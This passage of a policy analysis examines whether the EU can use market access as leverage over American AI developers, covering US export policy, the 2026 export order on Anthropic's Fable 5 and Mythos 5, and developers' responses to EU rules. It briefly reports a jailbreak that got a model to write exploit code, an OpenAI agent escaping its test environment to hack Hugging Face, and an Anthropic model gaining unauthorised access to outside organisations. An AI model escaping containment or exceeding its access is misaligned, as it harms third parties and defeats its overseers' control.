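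American officials partly agree about the pace. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents, identifies the main bottleneck as "limited and slow adoption" rather than a lack of models or tools. The Pentagon set up a board that meets monthly to remove barriers to AI, which suggests that its own staff have not been adopting the technology quickly.

This view is about how quickly institutions put models to use, so the rapid improvement of models since 2025 does not refute it. The improvement is still a reason for caution, because AI agents that can do much of the adaptation work themselves could shorten the delay.

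European rules would do less military harm if armies were slow to adopt AI. If an army needs two years to make good use of a new model, a few extra weeks of testing barely affect its strength, and *d* is close to zero. If automated research allows a lead of a few weeks to keep growing, the same delay could matter a great deal. The critics' argument against market leverage therefore depends on leaders believing something like the dominance doctrine, and the published strategies show only that leaders think AI is very important.

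### Foreign customers as a strategic gain

American policy since July 2025 also contradicts the critics' assumption that a worried government can write off the European market as lost revenue. The Action Plan commits the United States to exporting hardware, models, software, applications and standards to every country willing to join its AI alliance. It calls a failure to meet foreign demand "an unforced error" that would send these countries to America's rivals. Trump's stated aim was "to get the entire world running on the backbone of American technology", according to NTD's *Trump Releases AI Action Plan, Signs 3 Executive Orders*.

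On the day the plan came out, Trump also signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025). This executive order ties foreign use of American AI to "continued technological dominance". It created an export programme in which groups of companies propose complete packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications, for particular countries or regions. The government can support the chosen packages with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and insurance against political risk.

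In the bargaining model, *e* was positive because European revenue pays for research. Foreign adoption gives the US government a second reason to keep European customers. Suppose chips are so scarce that the developer can earn 50 of its 60 elsewhere and European sales add nothing to research. With *S* at 50,000, the threat then worked only against rules with a *d* below 0.006 points. If Washington believes that losing Europe to Chinese models would lower its chance of winning by half a point, the limit from its point of view rises to about 0.26 points. The half-point is invented, but the example shows that a developer short of chips might be happy to leave Europe while its government wanted it to stay.

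Higher stakes in the contest with China also make European customers more valuable, which is a serious problem for the refusal claim. If America withdrew, Washington would lose influence in Europe and Beijing might gain it. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks Europeans may find Chinese open-weight models hard to resist, since they are cheap to run and no American order can switch them off.

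This objection has two weaknesses. First, Washington may expect Europeans to keep buying American AI whatever happens. Second, it may value foreign adoption because adoption makes other countries dependent. *From consumers to code* (2025), published by the Swiss business school IMD, interprets the export programme this way and warns that countries with EU-style rules could be among the last to get new models. A government with that plan wants to sell to Europeans without letting them set the rules.

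### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure AI supply chains, shows how Washington pursues both aims. It covers critical minerals, chips, computing infrastructure and models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) counts 24 signatories, including Japan and South Korea. The EU joined in late June 2026 after France dropped its objections. According to Reiners, France had received informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American chip export controls, which could have affected ASML's machines.

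The EU received no guarantee, even an informal one, of future access to advanced American chips or models, which was the main request of Roberto Viola, the senior EU official who went to Washington to sign the declaration. Negele and colleagues had suggested that Europe could trade market access for such commitments. The EU neither made that trade nor threatened to close its market, so Pax Silica does not test market leverage. But it does suggest that Washington can obtain European cooperation without promising supplies in return.

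Washington also seems to want to keep its partners out of competing AI initiatives. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August 2026 that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed a wider American statement on AI. The draft says they cannot combine membership of Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Its immediate target was probably the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

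If Washington and Beijing considered foreign markets expendable, they would have little reason to compete for members in this way. The competition could give Europe some of the bargaining power that India had in the nuclear trade of the 1950s. But Europe has become more wary of Chinese technology in recent years, so a threat to turn to China is less believable.

### Making Europe change its rules

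A government that wants the European market but dislikes its rules can pressure the EU to change them, rather than obey them or leave. Trump's export order assigns the secretary of state to analyse foreign regulations that may make American AI less competitive. In an August 2025 speech that IMD quotes, White House technology director Michael Kratsios contrasted a "European model of fear and overregulation" with an American offer to "make a deal".

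Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that the United States wanted to be other countries' partner of choice in AI, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He also addressed reports that foreign governments were considering tighter rules for American technology companies, saying, "America cannot and will not accept that."

Later that month Trump told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations. In August 2025 he threatened additional tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports against countries that kept such rules. In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. In December, the US trade representative's office threatened European service companies with fees or restrictions and named the French AI developer Mistral as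 a possible target. Most of these threats concerned digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms, not the AI Act.

Such threats are powerful because they put much more than AI at risk. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. An extra 10 per cent tariff on those goods would cost €53 billion a year if trade did not shrink, although American importers would pay part of it. By comparison, the developer's entire European profit in the bargaining model was €60 billion over several years. A European government that supports strict AI rules may therefore hesitate to enforce them if its carmakers would suffer.

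It is much harder to say whether this pressure delayed the AI Act. In July 2025 the Commission ruled out any pause. The EU and the United States then agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Brussels had been discussing adjustments to the Act with the Trump administration. Also in November, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, and the EU adopted the change in July 2026. This timing is consistent with American influence.

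But the EU had its own reasons. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. Dozens of European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness shaped EU policy, also wanted to pause the high-risk rules. Timing can also be misleading, as it was earlier, when the Commission adopted a work programme that dropped a proposed law on liability for harm from AI on the same day as Vance's speech. The Commission is unlikely to have written the programme in response to a speech given that day.

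The best evidence that American pressure was not the main cause of the delay is that the rules for general-purpose models were not postponed. Those models most concern American frontier developers, so their rules should have been among the first to move if American pressure had been the main cause. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice for these models, but the Commission published a final version in July. The 2026 amendment left the dates for the rules unchanged, and enforcement began on schedule.

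Washington may still have played a smaller role. American companies also sell high-risk systems and benefit from the delay. American pressure could make the Commission slower to investigate or more lenient with fines, and neither effect would appear in the text of the law. The record supports, at most, the claim that American threats added to a case for delay that Europeans were already making.

### TikTok's algorithm

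In August 2020 President Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app, TikTok. Two weeks later China updated its list of restricted technology exports for the first time since 2008, adding personalised recommendations based on data analysis. The new entry covered the algorithm that chooses videos for TikTok's users, so ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to sell the algorithm abroad.

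That September, Reuters, citing three people, reported that Chinese officials would rather see TikTok close in the United States than accept a forced sale, because they thought a sale would make China look weak. ByteDance said the government had never suggested closing the app. If the report is right, the officials' preference is one of the clearest examples of the attitude behind the refusal claim.

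However, TikTok did not have to leave. Courts blocked Trump's first attempt to ban it, and in 2024 Congress passed a law requiring a sale or a ban. The app went offline for less than a day in January 2025, and Trump then postponed enforcement for a year. In January 2026 ByteDance completed a deal that moved control of American users' data and the recommendation algorithm to a new company, in which it kept just under 20 per cent. Chinese officials had agreed to let ByteDance license the algorithm instead of selling it, and the new company retrains it on American users' data.

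Both governments therefore accepted less than they had demanded. Washington got new owners but not a complete break with ByteDance, and Beijing let the algorithm be used without giving up ownership of it. The settlement was possible because the companies could split the product and Washington was unwilling to enforce its ban on an app with about 170 million American users.

The TikTok case only partly resembles a dispute over the AI Act. The United States wanted ByteDance to give up a business, while the EU wants developers to test and document their models. TikTok's algorithm was also valuable commercially rather than militarily, so China's reported preference for closure seems to have come from prestige and fear of setting a precedent. The US Navy had similar motives in its dispute with New Zealand.

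China's method could still be useful to Washington. The US government could require export licences for the technical details of how companies train frontier models, then refuse licences to send those details to the EU's AI Office. An American developer could then not fully comply with the AI Act, even if it wanted to. Brussels would have to accept less information, fine a company for obeying American law, or exclude its models.

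## Government conduct: who may use frontier models, 2025 to 2026

The Chinese government used export licensing to keep control of TikTok's algorithm, and the US government has done the same with AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration published licensing rules for the whole industry. In June 2026 the Trump administration sent one company a letter that cut off foreign users of two models.

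### The diffusion rule

The Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule a week before President Biden left office. It let a small group of close allies, including France and Germany, buy advanced chips almost freely, and kept China and other adversaries under a near-ban. Most other countries, including many EU members such as Poland and Portugal, faced a cap on how much computing power they could import. Negele and colleagues therefore cite the rule as a warning to Europe.

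The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the rule covered the weights and not the models themselves. A customer abroad, such as a Polish bank, could still have used an American model over the internet, because the weights would have stayed on the developer's computers. Developers of closed models guard their weights anyway, so this part of the rule would have cost them few sales.

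In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the administration's complaint that the rule had "stifled American innovation". The Commerce Department also objected that the rule treated friendly countries as second-tier. The rule never had time to cost American companies much, so it is evidence only of the two administrations' intentions. The previous administration was prepared to limit sales to NATO members for the sake of control, but the Trump administration, which talks more about winning the AI race, was not.

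### Mythos without Europe

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The Next Web reports that these were at first about 40 vetted American companies and some government bodies, and that British financial institutions were added later. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, Britain's AISI could also test the model, but no EU institution could.

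Anthropic chose these partners itself, although Digital Today reports that it told EU officials it needed government approval to provide Mythos to them. The European Commission met with the company four or five times and sent officials to San Francisco in late May to ask for access (Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026)). Thirty members of the European Parliament called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get the model. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a Commission spokesperson told reporters that once the AI Office had its enforcement powers in August, the Commission would make sure it got access if needed. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to let ENISA join Glasswing.

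The Commission sent officials to California to ask for Mythos. In the bargaining model, a customer pursuing the seller lowers *q*, the chance of exclusion. The Commission seems unlikely to ban the next model after asking for this one. However, ENISA wanted Mythos specifically to find flaws in European systems before attackers did. The Commission might be more willing to exclude a model that Europe does not need for its defence.

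### The order of 12 June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directing officials to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the NSA would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models it covered. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before they released a model to other "trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners. This part of the order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

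A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter in NewsTimes (2026). The scenario *Europe 2031*, published the day before, describes Washington rationing Europe's access to AI.

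The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everybody, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Blocking users by country is fairly easy, but it doesn't distinguish a German from an American in the same Boston office. The encryption controls of the 1990s had a similar side effect on Americans.

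### The stated danger

The US government ordered access to Fable 5 suspended after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

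Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. Several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. If these tests are right, almost all of the capability the Amazon researchers had uncovered was available abroad, and cutting off foreigners achieved very little. Anthropic had an interest in that result. Officials may also have feared that one bypass would lead to others, which might expose the underlying model's full hacking ability. Chinese developers did not match Mythos 5 in AISI's tests until the autumn, so there was an advantage to protect.

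Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State and Defense Departments, which review ordinary licence applications, therefore did not have to approve an order that cut off every American ally.

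### A doubtful but effective letter

Lutnick cited two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and the other concerns military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia. Using them to stop people worldwide from sending questions to a model was new. Mayer Brown notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred.

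The Harvard Law Review essay reaches a similar conclusion from the text of the regulations. A foreign user sees a model's answers but not its weights or code, so calling this a release of technology is a considerable stretch. The government could reply that a foreign company can train its own model on enough of those answers, a practice called distillation. According to the essay, this reply would probably not be enough, because the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner a finished program in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

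Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned the order. In a letter on 18 June, they asked Lutnick for its legal and factual basis (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and remained unrestricted. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued the government. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts had little time to rule.

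Anthropic disagreed with the June order but obeyed it the same day, despite its weak legal basis. Before the order, Just Security, an online law and policy journal, had predicted that courts would immediately frustrate any licensing scheme without plausible backing in statute. Anthropic's compliance is good evidence for the fourth premise of the case against market leverage, that a state can make its companies act on its own priorities. The bargaining model allowed for a government that had to pay a company to give up a market, but Washington only had to send a letter.

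### Europe asks for an exemption

The Commission's public response was mild, as Euronews reported two days after the order in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). That week, leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies met in France and discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban, according to three diplomats cited in Rose, Rinke and Payne's *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The partners could be countries or companies, The National (2026) reported. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz hoped for close coordination with Washington and said the technology's potential should be available to all countries.

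French President Emmanuel Macron made a more commercial argument, warning that American AI companies could lose value if they switched access off like a light (Newsday (2026)). This was the closest the European response came to market leverage, but it was a prediction about customers, not a threat to close the market. Customers who fear losing a service overnight may look for another supplier whether or not Brussels tells them to, so the danger to American companies does not depend on *q*. But that danger builds slowly, and an official who fears a cyberattack next week may give it little weight.

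A list of named organisations received an exemption before allied governments did. On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic another letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that let these organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered their foreign employees, so officials were now deciding access by employer rather than nationality.

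### Restoration and its price

On 30 June Lutnick announced that neither model required a licence any longer (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026)). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic shut it off.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for its tests and research. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

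With the licence requirement gone, Anthropic could legally give Mythos 5 to anyone, but it still acted as if it needed permission. It began with the approved American organisations and said it was coordinating with the government on adding others, including international partners.

Neither Anthropic nor the government seems to have published an estimate of the lost revenue. A hypothetical developer that earns $40 billion a year, a quarter of it from its newest model, would lose about $520 million if it couldn't sell that model for 19 days, or $260 million if older models kept half of the business. Anthropic's real loss may have been lower than this, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few customers can have depended on it yet. Nvidia's loss of $10.5 billion in sales from the H20 restriction was probably much larger.

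The lasting harm to American suppliers depends on how many foreign customers now distrust them. The risk-analysis company RANE (2026) warned that limits on frontier models could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. Any such lost sales will be as hard to measure as the lost encryption sales were.

### OpenAI's turn

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 government-approved companies, according to *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026). Tom's Hardware cites sources who say Lutnick had phoned OpenAI's chief executive,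 Sam Altman, to warn him against releasing the model publicly without approval.

OpenAI accepted the limits but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", partly because it kept the best tools from "global partners". On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, the administration approved a broad launch.

The limits on GPT-5.6 kept the model from nearly all Americans as well as from foreigners. A government that mainly wanted to preserve a lead over its rivals would have had little reason to do that. Officials seem to have worried about what any hacker could do with the models and wanted to give defenders time to prepare. That security concern is serious, but it differs from the belief in decisive strategic advantage on which the case against market leverage rests. It also fades for any particular model once developers have improved its safeguards or defenders have repaired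 their systems.

### Licensing in practice

The White House says its framework is voluntary, and in July an official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. But two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now choosing which organisations got early access to the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). Kessler told Congress that companies that did not follow the executive order's process now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

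Several commentators concluded that this was effectively licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and objects mostly to the secrecy and the room for favouritism.

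The critics' argument is stronger for the summer of 2026. No published rule required OpenAI to get approval for GPT-5.6, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and it waited until the administration agreed. It is harder to judge how the system has worked since then, because officials finished the framework in early August and kept it private, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. The Information found in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

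For Europe, the most important open question is who counts as a trusted partner. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. In October Conner (2026) was still asking, in *The Many Open Questions*, whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Congress may force some answers. After the Democrats won the midterm elections, the law firm WilmerHale predicted more congressional oversight in its advice to clients, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), and urged companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments.

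### ENISA gets Mythos

In September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, three months after the first partners had received it. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use it only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's AISI had not received that version either, according to an insider. Negotiations over the terms of ENISA's access had taken months, and the American order had interrupted them. By contrast, ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release on 3 September.

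It is unclear whether market leverage won Europe access to Mythos 5. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the Commission has not said whether pressure brought about the agreement. The agreement came after the Commission gained its enforcement powers over frontier developers on 2 August, and the Commission had a plausible legal route because Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with Fable 5, which was on sale in Europe. But Anthropic had agreed in principle two months before those powers took effect, and OpenAI had already been offering the EU its models without being forced to. At most, Europe's legal powers helped it get an older version of a model late. They could not have secured the model in June, because American law then forbade Anthropic to supply it.

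Ordinary European customers regained access to Fable 5 in July 2026, and Washington does not appear to have cut them off from any generally released model between then and December. But the EU has no promise that this will continue, even though it joined Pax Silica.

### Principle or panic

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, suggests that the order to Anthropic may be the start of a wider shift towards treating AI development as a security matter. On this reading, the US government put security ahead of the interests of its companies' customers as soon as the two conflicted.

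Reiners, writing for the think tank CEPA, thinks Europeans overreacted. Reiners describes the order as a "kneejerk response" to an alleged jailbreak and says the administration used export controls because it had no other tool. If Washington wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so with less damage to its own most profitable companies. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects instead that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which it was already fighting over military uses of Claude. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that this isn't the full explanation, because OpenAI had no such quarrel with the government.

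Reiners's account fits the order best. Lutnick sent the letter three days after the models came out, without an interagency review, and withdrew it after Anthropic added a classifier and made some promises. Officials who move that fast have probably not compared the value of foreign markets with the danger, so the order is weak evidence of how they would weigh the two in a long dispute. But haste does not explain why the administration, which had months to reconsider, gave up the emergency measure and kept its influence over who gets new models first.

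Reiners may also overestimate the damage a second order would do. The June order was so disruptive largely because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones. If developers start to verify who their customers are, or if officials keep lists of approved organisations, Washington could cut off Europeans next time and leave Americans connected. The order would still sacrifice European sales, but it would not anger millions of American users.

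The episode supports the control claim better than the diffusion rule does, because this time the government actually stopped sales, to both allies and rivals, apparently without knowing what they were worth. But the stoppage lasted less than three weeks, compared with 15 years for the satellite rules. The events in June do not show that Washington would give up the European AI market for even a year.

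The episode offers almost no evidence about the refusal claim, because no European rule was in dispute. The Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act against frontier developers, and Anthropic and the Europeans both wanted sales to continue.

The order could still weaken Europe's leverage indirectly, by making European revenue less certain. Suppose the developer in the bargaining model's first example expects a 20 per cent chance that Washington will close the European market anyway. Its expected profit there falls from €60 billion to €48 billion, and the limit on *d* falls from 0.56 to 0.44 points. A 19-day interruption would hardly change these figures, so the effect depends on whether developers expect a longer one.

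## Company conduct: what AI developers do when rules and markets conflict

The refusal claim is about obeying a foreign government, whereas Anthropic obeyed its own in June 2026. European regulators have made demands of foreign AI developers several times since 2023, and no leading developer has left the EU in response. Developers have instead delayed products, left out features, complied in part or lobbied for softer rules.

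### Delaying, leaving out and leaving

One of the cleaner tests came before the AI Act, when Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then reopened it four weeks later with an age check, a fuller explanation of how it used personal data, and a form for objecting to that use. In the bargaining model's terms, *q* was 1 and the changes cost little. OpenAI made them even though it stood to lose only one national market.

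In May 2023 Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act, then a draft, but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. He was worried that the law would class OpenAI's models as high-risk. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. The next month *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied officials to keep general-purpose models out of the high-risk class, and the final law did set separate rules for them. It is hard to say how much the threat contributed to this. According to *The EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, the rules for these models nearly derailed the law because of fears that they would harm European developers such as Mistral.

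Meta went further and withheld models. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for the multimodal versions of Llama 3.2, released that September, gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. But the text-only versions stayed available, and Europeans could still use products that others had built on the multimodal ones. Meta objected mainly to privacy law, because it wanted to train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts.

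Meta gave the Llama models away, so withholding them from Europe cost it hardly any revenue, and it kept selling advertising there. A company with almost no *M* at stake can withhold a product rather than comply with a rule, whatever it believes about the AI race.

| Case | Rule at issue | Developer's response | What Europeans lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Privacy law | Blocked the service, then changed it | Four weeks of access |
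| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | Privacy law | Released it later in the EU | Almost four months, compared with Americans |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models, 2024 | Mainly privacy law | Withheld the licence | Some versions of a free model |
| DeepSeek's app in Italy, 2025 | Privacy law | Denied that EU law applied to it | The app, in one country |
| Claude's text watermark, 2026 | AI Act | Complied worldwide | Nothing |

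The Chinese developer DeepSeek came closest to refusing outright. It told the Italian authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply. The authority ordered a block, but the app was free, and anyone in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models.

Delays and missing features in Europe don't slow the version at home, so a government that cares only about its lead has no reason to object to them. Only leaving Europe completely would put that whole market at risk, and none of these companies did so. But privacy law has little to do with military power, so these cases show what companies do when *d* is close to zero.

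### Who signed the code

The code of practice for general-purpose models has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last is for developers of models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects these developers to test and secure their models. Developers must define in advance how much systemic risk they will accept, and may continue developing, selling or using a model only if its risk stays within that limit. In principle this commits them to stop training a model that looks too dangerous, but each developer sets its own limit and so decides how strict the commitment is.

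Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all three chapters of the code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and complained that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that its copyright provisions overreached. Meta refused to sign any of the chapters. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

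A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the law, as Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out. Lawfare adds that the Commission promised signatories more trust and warned other developers to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. But the benefit of signing is fairly modest. Slaughter and May notes that, under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and that the code seems to go further than the Act in many areas. Meta may have declined to sign because it preferred to argue its own case.

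xAI's choice is harder to square with the refusal claim. It accepted the one chapter that might slow a frontier developer down and rejected the one about copyright. If developers feared above all that European rules would cost them the race, xAI should have done the opposite.

### The AI Office starts asking

Until August 2026 the AI Office could not fine developers, so it relied on their voluntary cooperation. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in March an official from the Office said larger developers had been hesitant to share information, including the training data summary that the law already required, while some smaller ones had been more forthcoming. Developers that ignore a simple duty and keep selling while nobody can fine them are behaving as the model predicts when *q* is low.

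The European Commission sent its first formal information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests covered safety, security and training. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) notes that the Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that some developers got no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU.

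Two incidents that summer gave the AI Office its first difficult case. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

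Both companies had given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By early December, the Commission had apparently not fined anyone or restricted any model, and neither company seems to have threatened to leave. These four months rule out the prediction that developers would leave as soon as Europe could enforce its rules, but they are too short a time to tell whether the Commission would ever carry out Regnier's threat.

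### Does compliance travel with the model?

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argues that companies can vary AI compliance by market more easily than they could vary privacy compliance. To obey the EU's privacy law, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process data, and then had no reason to keep weaker systems running elsewhere. An AI developer can use the same trained model in every market and change the documentation that comes with it. It can give European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the legal minimum, and the second set of documents costs little because the expensive work of building the model is already done.

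*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a 2025 argument by Iradukunda, written for the ILINA Program, an African AI safety group. Iradukunda argues that signatories will follow the EU's code everywhere, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and not to the products built on it, and customising a model for each market would be expensive.

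Christoph and Iradukunda disagree less than they seem to, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. If the EU requires changes to the model itself, and specifies them early enough, they could shape what developers do worldwide. Who is right then depends on the duty. Iradukunda's argument works well for security and testing. A developer has to protect a model's weights from thieves wherever it stores them, so doing this only for Europe makes no sense. It would also still know about any dangerous ability it discovered while testing for the AI Office. The argument works less well for safeguards such as a classifier that blocks harmful requests, because the classifier is separate from the model and a developer could turn it off outside Europe.

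Christoph (2026) argues in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that Europe can gain influence through evaluation reports. If the AI Office standardised these reports so that regulators in Tokyo or Canberra could use them too, a developer would save money by writing one report instead of five. This works only if other regulators want the report. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without frontier developers, including the EU, and found that only the EU has a binding requirement for model developers to evaluate their models. For now, then, a developer has few other regulators to send a European report to.

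The best evidence so far comes from an AI Act rule that, since 2 August 2026, has required companies to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the company's method. When a language model writes, several words would often do equally well, and a random number decides between them. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words produce that number instead. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices in a long enough passage fit the pattern.

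Anthropic is applying the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region, even though a label should be easy to vary by country. This is a de facto Brussels effect. According to Slaughter and May, the announcement angered many users, partly because the watermark influences which words the model picks. The firm suspects that the decision may have had more to do with saving computing power, since running separate versions of a model for different regions takes a lot of it. That would still be a reason to think *F*, the cost of a separate European version, is higher than it appears, as it was for encryption software in the 1990s.

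The effect may not last, and other companies may not copy it. Anthropic says it will keep looking at other approaches. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that OpenAI's marking has so far focused on images and audio. The watermark also has almost no effect on what a model can do, so Anthropic gave up none of its lead by extending it to Americans.

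### Before the sale, and without one

A few of the Act's duties for models cover the period before a model is sold in the EU. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, and it may learn this before training ends. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, so once the model is on sale, the AI Office can ask how its developer handled it before then.

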